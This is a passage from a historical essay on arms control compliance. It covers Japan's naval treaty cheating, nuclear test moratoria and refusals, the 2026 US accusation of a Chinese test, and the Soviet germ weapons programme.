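| Light cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

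Across the four ship types added in 1930, Japan was allowed 69.75 per cent of the American tonnage. The United States also agreed to build its last three heavy cruisers slowly, so it would have no more than 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers until 1936, and Japan would have 72 per cent of the American tonnage in that type. That figure would fall to 60 per cent only after the next conference, where Japan could reopen the question.

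Britain was the host this time, and its codebreakers read the delegates' messages. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* counts 397 intercepted messages and reports that the British had almost completely penetrated the Japanese codes. The codebreakers took five weeks to read one Japanese cable of 8 February, but only five days to read the cable of 14 March in which the Japanese delegates recommended a compromise.

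Peter Mauch, who analyses the cables in Webster's collection, describes the split in the Japanese navy. The "treaty faction" thought that even a 70 per cent ratio would not be enough to defeat a country with America's industry, and that an unrestricted arms race might leave Japan with a much worse ratio. The "fleet faction", led by Kato Kanji, thought that Japan could reach 70 per cent by competing if the talks failed. Kato's objections were partly technical. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Castle relayed a Tokyo newspaper's report that Kato had complained to the prime minister about the 60 per cent ratio in heavy cruisers and Japan's inability to build new submarines before 1936.

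The government signed anyway. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* reports that Kato then tried to appeal to the emperor, and that the navy claimed the cabinet had infringed the emperor's right of supreme command. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi in November 1930, and Hamaguchi died the next year. In May 1932 young naval officers took part in the murder of another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Three of the officers involved in the plot came from the academy classes affected by the 1922 cuts.

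### Would Japan have done better in a race?

Kato Tomosaburo was right about American capacity. In 1920 the United States made about 42 million tons of steel, and Japan made less than one million. At Geneva the American admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that if they refused the 10:6 ratio, his country would use its unlimited wealth to achieve it through a naval race.

Congress was much less willing to spend that wealth than Jones implied. It did not pay for a fleet of the size the treaties allowed, and the United States began no destroyers between the early 1920s and 1932. By a common estimate, the American navy was at about 65 per cent of its treaty strength in 1933 and the Japanese navy at about 95 per cent. Congress might also never have finished the huge 1916 building programme that Hughes gave up. On this evidence, the fleet faction had a reasonable case, at least for the 1920s.

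The United States voluntarily kept its navy below its treaty limit, partly because the treaty also limited Japan. Congress might not have neglected the American fleet if Japan had been building the sixteen modern capital ships its navy had planned before 1922. Japan would also have struggled to afford those ships. It was probably better off under the treaty than it could have been in a race.

### Cheating on weight

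Japan largely obeyed the rules that others could check by counting. It gave up the capital ships it had promised to, and it began no new battleships while the treaties were in force. When it began rebuilding its four oldest battlecruisers in 1924, it added armour and underwater protection within the permitted weight. Osprey Publishing notes that Japan left their propulsion unchanged, as the treaty required, and that the ships became slower as a result.

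Japan cheated on the weight of its cruisers. It declared its Myoko-class heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced about 11,000, and the Takao class that followed was even heavier. Some of the excess came from poor design, because the constructors underestimated weights while the General Staff kept asking for more weapons. But the navy knew the true figures once the ships were afloat and kept reporting the false ones.

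The next treaty incorporated the false figures. In 1930 Japan had twelve heavy cruisers built or under construction. It declared four at 7,100 tons each and eight at 10,000, for a total of 108,400 tons, exactly the limit that the London treaty set. Their real total was probably about 120,000 tons, or 67 per cent of the American allowance. Japan had thus regained most of the difference between the ratio it had accepted and the one its admirals wanted.

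This kind of cheating was hard to prove. An extra 1,000 tons lowers a ship of that size by roughly 40 centimetres, but its fuel weighed more than 2,000 tons, so an observer could not tell whether a ship low in the water was overweight or full of oil. Foreign experts were still suspicious. When Japan declared the Mogami, a cruiser with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, at 8,500 tons, the head of British warship design reportedly said that the Japanese must be building it out of cardboard or lying. It displaced about 11,000 tons, but the treaties gave him no right to measure it.

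Cheating on cruisers gave Japan a real but small advantage. Exceeding the tonnage limit by a tenth allowed more guns, speed or armour on each ship, but it could not offset a deficit of 210,000 tons of battleships. If being behind in a weapon drives states to cheat on it, Japan should have been most tempted to cheat on battleships, where the gap was largest. It cheated instead on cruisers, where nobody could see the extra weight, which suggests that the chance of detection mattered more than the size of the gap.

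### What the other signatories did

Italy cheated at least as much as Japan. Its four Zara-class heavy cruisers each exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by 1,300 to 1,700 tons. In 1934 it began the battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, which it declared at 35,000 tons but which displaced more than 40,000. In 1936 an explosion on board forced one of the cruisers, the *Gorizia*, into dry dock at Gibraltar, where British engineers secretly established that it was well over the limit. The British government apparently chose not to protest, so detection changed nothing, as Iklé would have predicted.

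The United States and Britain preferred to interpret the text loosely. The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* displaced about 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000. The treaty allowed an extra 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack when a country reconstructed an existing ship, and the Americans applied this rule to the two unfinished carriers. The US Navy listed them at 33,000 tons, with a note that the figure left out the allowance. It also raised the elevation of its older battleships' guns to give them longer range, after Britain had objected that this broke the rules on reconstruction. British designers did not count the water in their new battleships' anti-torpedo compartments toward displacement.

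These were self-serving readings of the treaty, but the Americans mostly argued for theirs openly. The contrast with Japan is sharper in cruisers. Early American heavy cruisers were about 900 tons under the limit because their designers had been too cautious, and the British ones were close to the limit.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* names Germany and Japan as the interwar navies that cheated, and Italy belongs on that list. Drawing on a century of treaties, including these two, Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States follows agreements to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they are inconvenient. The *Lexington* does not fit her claim about the United States. Her claim about adversaries does not fit Japan very well either, since Japan kept to the battleship limits, by far the most inconvenient part of the treaty, for as long as they bound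 it.

The followers cheated more than the leaders, but France, which had the same quota as Italy, built heavy cruisers close to their declared weight. France exceeded its allowance for new ships when it began the battleship *Richelieu* in 1935, but it did so openly. Japan, Italy, Germany and France were all in second place or worse, but only the first three meant to expand by force in the 1930s. Five navies are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that a government's aims matter at least as much as its rank.

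### Building what the treaties did not cover

Japan put far more effort into building up the kinds of warship the treaties still left room for than into cheating, and the treaties encouraged this. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, the battleship quotas were mostly full in 1922 and the carrier quotas mostly empty. Each signatory could also convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later led the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Pen and Sword's *Warships After London*, Japan and France took particular advantage of the lack of limits on cruisers and submarines in the 1920s to make up for their inferiority in capital ships. Japanese planners wanted large, fast submarines to wear down the American battle fleet as it crossed the Pacific.

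The treaties' definitions created an incentive to build ships just outside them. The Washington Treaty counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, so in 1929 Japan began a smaller one, the *Ryujo*. The London Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of any size, while Japan was still building the ship. But it exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan designed torpedo boats with almost a destroyer's armament and a declared displacement below that limit. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 men. The navy then had to strengthen or ballast many other ships, which is one reason the Mogami class became so heavy.

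In other projects, Japan prepared for the end of the treaty limits. The *Mogami*'s guns made it a light cruiser, a type for which Japan still had unused tonnage. But its designers made the turret mountings large enough for 8-inch guns, which Japan installed in 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had expired. Planning to rearm the ship was not cheating, although understating its weight was. Japan also built submarine tenders and seaplane carriers that its shipyards could later convert into aircraft carriers. The first of these, the tender *Taigei*, was legal because the London treaty exempted slow support ships without flight decks. These ships reduced the time Japan would need to expand its fleet beyond the limits, without breaking any rule on numbers.

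The most valuable substitutes were weapons that no treaty mentioned, so better inspection of treaty limits would not have caught them. By 1933 Japan had developed a torpedo that ran on pure oxygen instead of compressed air. It could travel about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, several times as far as the American destroyer torpedo at a similar speed. The Allies did not understand what it could do until well into the war. In the early 1930s the navy also began developing long-range bombers that could attack ships from land bases, largely to offset its shortage of battleships. In December 1941 such bombers sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya.

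### The islands nobody could visit

Many Americans believed that Japan was secretly fortifying the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands, which it had taken from Germany in 1914. The Washington Treaty did not name these islands, but Japan governed them under a League of Nations mandate that banned military bases and fortifications, and it had separately promised the United States to respect that ban. The League examined Japan's annual reports but did not send inspectors. Japan kept most foreigners out, and suspicion grew when Earl Ellis, an American marine officer travelling as a spy, died on Palau in 1923.

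The claim that Japan was fortifying its mandated Pacific islands was mostly wrong for the treaty years. The historian Mark Peattie, who studied the islands under Japanese rule, found no convincing evidence of fortifications there before the late 1930s. From the mid-1930s Japan did build airfields and improve harbours that could serve both military and civilian purposes, which makes preparation hard to distinguish from violation. Serious military construction began only around 1939 and 1940. By then Japan had left the League and the Washington Treaty had expired, although the mandate's ban on fortifications arguably still applied.

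Japan was therefore hiding much less than the Americans supposed, as Iraq was later. It might have reassured them by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would have seen the harbours and anchorages that both navies expected to fight over.

### Leaving openly

On 29 December 1934 Japan formally renounced the Washington Treaty, as EBSCO records. The treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice, so Japan acted two days before the deadline. Japan's notice ended the treaty for every member at the end of 1936, and the London treaty expired on the same day by its own terms. Japan attended one more conference, demanded the same upper limit for all the main navies, and walked out in January 1936 when the others refused.

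Japan gave notice after the fleet faction had won the argument at home. Its military position had not suddenly worsened. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and left the League after the League condemned it, and in 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced leading members of the treaty faction into retirement. The prime minister who gave notice, Admiral Okada Keisuke, had himself belonged to the treaty faction in 1930. In March 1934 Congress had authorised the American navy to build up to its treaty limits, so Japan was also about to lose the advantage it had gained while the United States built less than the treaties allowed.

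Leaving the treaties let Japan build far larger ships than small-scale cheating would have allowed. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns. It hid the ship's size so well that the Americans did not learn it until the war. When Britain, the United States and France asked in 1938 whether Japan was building beyond the old 35,000-ton limit, Japan, which no longer had any duty to answer, declined to say.

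Without a treaty, the race went as Kato Tomosaburo had expected. In July 1940 Congress authorised 1.3 million tons of new warships, more than the entire Japanese navy. By December 1941 Japan had just over 70 per cent of American naval strength, the ratio it had wanted since 1907, but its naval staff expected the ratio to fall to 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944. Powell's model shows why a state in that position may prefer to fight at once. But the falling ratio was only one reason for the attack on Pearl Harbor. Record's study of the decision, written for the US Army, puts more weight on Japan's belief in late 1941 that it had to choose between economic suffocation and giving up its empire on the Asian mainland.

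## States that refused a nuclear freeze until they had caught up

Unlike Japan, which accepted second place at sea and kept its main promises for fourteen years, the Soviet Union refused second place in 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed putting all dangerous atomic work under international control.

Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, from mining uranium to running reactors, and would inspect the rest. A state that built weapons in secret would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

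The plan would take effect in stages, for which Baruch gave no dates. The authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium, so foreign experts would enter Soviet territory early. It would then take over the mines and plants. The United States would wait until the system of control was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over the last of its knowledge.

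Soviet leaders saw that they would have to give up their secrecy and their programme before the United States gave up anything irreversible. If the arrangement collapsed halfway, the Americans would still have their bombs. Even if it succeeded, American scientists would know from experience how to build more, and Soviet scientists would not. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Truman's view gave the Soviets reason to worry. He told Baruch in July that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

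Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order on 19 June. Every state would ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and governments would work out the details of control afterwards. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before there was a system to check that other states were complying.

American distrust was justified, because Stalin had set up a committee to run a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. In April 1946 his government founded a weapons laboratory at Sarov. Its designers could use a description of the American plutonium bomb that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given to Soviet intelligence. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946. A few days later the UN commission approved Baruch's plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without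 Soviet consent.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949, several years earlier than most American analysts had expected. Stalin had refused to sign either plan, so his bomb programme broke no agreement. If he had signed one, he would have had to stop the programme or hide it.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs, and the fallout had alarmed people around the world. The three governments opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on 31 October. They also suspended testing, though the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in early November before it stopped. Each government announced its suspension separately, and they signed no agreement. The halt favoured the United States, which had conducted more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union.

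These promises soon weakened. In August 1959 the Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. In December President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice first. France, which was not part of the talks, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. It carried out more than fifty tests in little over two months, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, while his diplomats were still negotiating. The United States had prepared much less and at first could respond only with small underground tests.

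The Soviet Union left the testing moratorium at very short notice after preparing in secret, and Khrushchev certainly misled the other side about his intentions. American critics of arms control have often called this a violation, but the Soviet Union had no treaty to break. Eisenhower had already released the United States from its promise, and the French tests arguably met the condition that Moscow had attached to its own promise.

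The United States had also done secret work during the moratorium. In 1960 and 1961 Los Alamos conducted about 35 hydronuclear experiments, in which nuclear material briefly sustains a chain reaction but releases very little energy. Each of these released less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower's government treated them as safety experiments that the moratorium did not cover. The three governments had never agreed on how small an explosion had to be to not count as a test.

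### Three inspections or seven

A ban on all tests required a way to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, which seismometers could not always do. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. The two governments also disagreed about how inspectors would work and about the wording of the treaty.

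Daley argues that each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate, not a technical calculation. The Soviet Union also had to consider what inspectors might learn about its other secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off. American opponents of a ban argued that a state might hide a test by decoupling, which means exploding the bomb inside a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. Daley notes that the technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces an evader would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how difficult the operation would be.

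The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the dispute. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory, but allowed underground tests. Downs and colleagues would call this treaty shallow. Both superpowers had finished large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and both conducted most of their tests underground after signing. Their compliance with the ban on atmospheric tests is therefore weak evidence of whether either would have kept a full ban.

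### Why France and China refused

The 1963 test ban treaty was much harder on countries that were just starting to build weapons, because testing underground was more difficult and expensive for them. President de Gaulle said in July 1963 that the treaty would leave the American and Soviet arsenals intact, and that France would not give up its own weapons while others kept theirs. Kennedy suggested that the allies might help France find alternatives to atmospheric tests, but de Gaulle still refused to sign. France tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968 and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974.

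China called the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty a fraud. It argued that the three nuclear powers wanted to consolidate their monopoly and restrict everyone else, and it called for the destruction of all nuclear weapons instead. This was propaganda from a government preparing to test a bomb, but China was right about the motive. In 1959 the Soviet Union had cited the test ban talks when it refused to give China a sample bomb it had promised. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

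China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The United States had considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it. By refusing a freeze, China got most of what it would have gained by successfully cheating on one, without having to deceive inspectors or break a treaty. A state that can refuse with so few consequences has little reason to sign and cheat.

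### China's signature in 1996

In 1986 two of China's leading weapons designers, Deng Jiaxian and Yu Min, sent the government a proposal to speed up testing. They argued that American and Soviet designs were approaching their theoretical limits, so the superpowers could stop testing without losing much and might then use a ban to hold others back. China, they said, was at a critical stage and would lose the most if a ban came too soon. The proposal is unusually direct evidence of how officials in a state that was behind saw a coming freeze.

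China kept testing after the other nuclear powers began to stop. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) counts ten documented explosions at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, between 1990 and 1996. *The Lop Nor nuclear explosions of 10 June and 7 October 1994* (1994), a report by the Norwegian test-monitoring foundation NORSAR, covers two of them. Both took place while diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a complete test ban. China has revealed little about why it ran these tests, but Western analysts generally think they produced a smaller thermonuclear warhead, light enough for a new generation of missiles carried on trucks and submarines.

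China conducted its last acknowledged nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) gives the usual count of 45 Chinese tests. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* (Rodgers and Bermudez) counts 64 Chinese tests and 1,054 American ones.

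China accepted a halt to nuclear testing that left it with roughly one test for every 23 American ones. It had not caught up with the United States, but it had probably obtained the warhead it most needed. It had other reasons to accept, including pressure from countries without nuclear weapons and the limits the ban would place on American designers. During the negotiations, China made inspections harder to approve by insisting that each on-site inspection receive the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council.

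The treaty has still not entered into force, because eight of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so, and a ninth, Russia, has withdrawn its ratification. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, Spring (1999) urged the US Senate to reject the treaty, which it did a few days later. He argued that nobody could reliably detect very small tests, so the ban was "all but certain to result in cheating". He added that China or Russia could veto any punishment in the Security Council, the problem Baruch had tried to solve in 1946.

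### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the United States accused China of the kind of cheating Spring had predicted. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. The American delegation circulated his speech in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno 2026). Liang calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

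China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The timing gives this reply some support, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno raised the Chinese tests while explaining what Trump had meant.

The first public technical evidence appeared to favour China but could not rule out a small test. On the day of the speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, said in a statement that its worldwide network of sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question (CTBTO, 2026). China's ambassador, Li Song, cited Floyd as proof that the accusation was false (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But Floyd had also said that the network can detect explosions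 equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a smaller one, and the United States was alleging that China had concealed its test.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, described a magnitude 2.75 signal recorded at a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from Lop Nur. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). The same day Floyd confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that these data alone could not establish their cause with confidence (CTBTO).

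According to Liang, NORSAR found the signal independently. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Explosions often produce this pattern, but small earthquakes can too, especially when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the site's northern tunnels taken in March 2020 and three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that the site is large and that a test might leave no visible trace.

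The size of the signal gives a rough idea of what China could have learned. By a common rule for explosions in hard rock, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT. But decoupling in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, according to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang cites. The true yield might then have been 100 to 200 tons, although the rule is unreliable for such small events. The report concluded that tests under 100 tons are useful mainly for safety and for simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tons could help a state improve its designs. It also warned that a state hiding a test could not be sure how much decoupling it would achieve.

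Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, argues that China's limited test record gives it strong incentives to collect more data as it modernises its arsenal. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China may have wanted smaller warheads, so that each missile could carry several, but they also consider the possibility that a safety experiment accidentally produced a nuclear yield. They think the treaty does not define exactly what counts as a test. But Liang says the negotiators all understood it to forbid any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The hydronuclear experiments that Los Alamos conducted during the earlier moratorium would break that rule.

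But being in second place cannot be the whole explanation. American officials have also accused Russia, which inherited a far larger test record than China's, of secret supercritical tests. If both accusations are true, weak verification of very small tests seems to have tempted Russia, a near-equal of the United States, as well as China, which was behind.

The public evidence is consistent with a small Chinese nuclear test but does not establish one. American agencies may have better evidence they have not released. PISM, a Polish research institute, noted on 17 February in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) that no other government had confirmed the American claim. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground. The experiment was meant to help it detect low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says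 it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of testing the United States accuses China of hiding.

In his speech, DiNanno quoted Iklé on the importance of consequences after detection. The obvious American response would be to resume testing, but Rombach, like Rodgers and Bermudez, thinks China would gain more than the United States from renewed testing because it has more to learn. If they are right, this punishment would give China a legitimate way to obtain what it has allegedly sought in secret.

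### What happens when refusals count

Six states refused an important nuclear freeze, and each of them tested bombs afterwards.

| State | Freeze it refused | What it did next | First test ban it signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Baruch Plan, 1946 | First bomb, 1949 | Limited ban, 1963 |
| France | Limited ban, 1963 | Hydrogen bomb, 1968 | Comprehensive ban, 1996 |
| China | Limited ban, 1963 | First bomb, 1964; hydrogen bomb, 1967 | Comprehensive ban, 1996 |
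| India | Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Tests in 1998 | Limited ban, 1963 |
| Pakistan | Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Tests in 1998 | Limited ban, 1963 |
| North Korea | Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Six tests, 2006 to 2017 | None |

India does not fit the pattern perfectly. It signed the limited test ban in 1963, before it had a nuclear device to test, and its first explosion, in 1974, was underground, as that treaty allowed. It refused the comprehensive test ban partly because the treaty set no timetable for the existing nuclear powers to disarm, and it refused the Non-Proliferation Treaty for similar reasons.

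Six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons signed the comprehensive test ban: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and Israel. Nobody has publicly proved that any of the six has tested since signing, but the United States has accused two of them of doing so. A study of signatories alone would find between zero and two violators. India, Pakistan and North Korea did not sign, and all three have tested. Including them, between three and five of the nine have tested since 1996.

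The second figure is a better estimate of how often a state with nuclear weapons wanted to test badly enough to do so despite the ban, though it is not a rate of cheating, because the refusers broke no promise under that treaty. The states with the strongest reasons to test mostly did not join, so we cannot infer from the signatories' good record how those states would have behaved if they had. They might have cheated, as Germany did after the Allies forced an agreement on it. Some might have complied if the treaty had offered them better terms.

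## The Soviet Union's two records: germ weapons and nuclear missiles after 1972

By 1972 the Soviet Union had less reason to refuse arms control, because it had overtaken the United States in the number of long-range land-based missiles. On 10 April it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. On 26 May it signed two agreements on nuclear forces with the United States. SALT I capped the number of missile launchers, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences. Each side would check the other's compliance with these two agreements mainly by satellite.

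The Soviet government broke the germ weapons treaty on an enormous scale but kept to the main limits on missiles. The same leaders signed that treaty and the two missile agreements within seven weeks, so neither national character nor ideology can explain the difference.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon had made the germ weapons treaty possible by announcing in November 1969 that the United States would give up its biological weapons. The Americans destroyed their stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain, which had also ended its programme, proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the superpowers then negotiated the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. A state that suspected a violation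 could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Central Committee of the Communist Party approved a massive expansion of a germ weapons programme that had existed since 1928. The Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons.

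Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, which the government set up in 1974 and presented as a civilian organisation, but which answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, which ran the military side of the programme. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the country already had a large industry using microbes to make medicines and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a plausible cover.

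Lecture slides from a University of Maryland research centre, CISSM (2013), describe two layers of cover story inside the institutes. Most people were told that an institute did civilian work, while those who needed to know more were told that it was developing defences against germ weapons, which the treaty allowed. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia with a staff of 4,200, only 30 people had clearance to know that the work was offensive. Others may have guessed, and one senior scientist later said that only a child could have failed to understand. When *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force, it left out the two articles that set out what states were banned from doing and what they had to destroy.

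Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. They included at least seven or eight reserve plants, which together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if the government expected a major war. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the whole programme's workforce at about 60,000. These figures depend heavily on former insiders because the military archives are still closed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the first senior defector described an effort ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated.

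The programme added less to Soviet military power than its size suggests. Its weapons could not reach the United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China. The new biology had not yet changed the stockpile, which in 1990 still consisted of older strains. After a decade of interviews, Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, still could not say whom the Soviet Union meant to attack with these weapons, or when.

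### How the secret came out

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Maintenance workers at a military plant had failed to replace a filter, and spores escaped through a vent. The Soviet government said the victims had eaten contaminated meat.

Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace what the Americans knew about the accident. The first rumours reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. The United States had collected this evidence at the time, but its analysts understood it only after they heard the rumours.

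The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on germ weapons, to review the evidence. He doubted the American explanation, and in 1988 he called the Soviet one "completely plausible". He changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992 and 1993. Tissue samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. But Meselson thought that less than a gram might have escaped, so the laboratory might have been doing permitted defensive work. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have escaped, and experts still disagreed about whether the accident proved a violation.

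Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet germ weapons programme. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to show how Soviet officials responded. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed giving the West a little more information about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of Soviet denials, and the Foreign Ministry backed down. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow.

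Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between then and July 1991 when senior Western officials pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to close the programme. Gorbachev knew about it by then but repeatedly denied that it existed. The talking points that officials drafted for Shevardnadze to use with the American secretary of state in August 1990 included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

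Western governments made these complaints in private because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters, including the future of Germany, and did not want to weaken him at home. He therefore faced few consequences for his denials, and the work continued for nearly two years after the protest. In terms of the detection model, the West had found the program, but L was still close to zero.

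Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, told President Bush in February 1992 that the Soviet Union had violated the convention, and he said so publicly in May. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. He banned the programme by decree but left the officials who had run it in their posts. Alibek defected to the United States that autumn.

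In September 1992 Russia promised to let American and British experts into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then insisted on settling definitions and procedures first, and demanded access to American military laboratories overseas in return. The talks ended in 1996 without any visits to the main military sites. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive.

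The US State Department has assessed since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme in violation of the convention. Before that, the United States had mostly reported that it could not tell whether Russia was complying. The public versions of the department's reports contain little of the evidence behind the stronger finding, which Russia denies. The department has also found that China and North Korea have failed to comply with the convention, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports.

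### Why the Soviet government broke the germ weapons treaty

Soviet biology was far behind Western biology in 1970. Stalin had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet geneticists had lost their jobs and some had lost their lives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who became a scientific adviser to the Politburo, feared that genetic engineering would widen the gap. Pasechnik heard from colleagues that Ovchinnikov had written to the Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971, arguing that the country's defence depended on using the new biology to develop germ weapons.

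Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov was "playing the military card" to get money for his field. In a story that Zilinskas admits may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov complains that the leadership would not pay for ten new medicines and adds, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Most of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought he had done more than anyone else to win the leadership's support.

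In the early 1970s the Soviet General Staff thought the United States was ahead in missile quality, multiple warheads and the command of nuclear forces. Zilinskas argues that secret germ weapons offered a way to shift the balance. But some Defence Ministry officials thought the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal had made germ weapons unnecessary.

Inferiority better explains why the scientists wanted money than why the government broke the treaty. The United States had given up its germ weapons, so the two countries would have been level if the Soviet Union had done the same. The Soviet government could also have caught up in biology without cheating. The convention allowed civilian and defensive research, and in 1974 the government ordered a large biotechnology programme for medicine, farming and industry.

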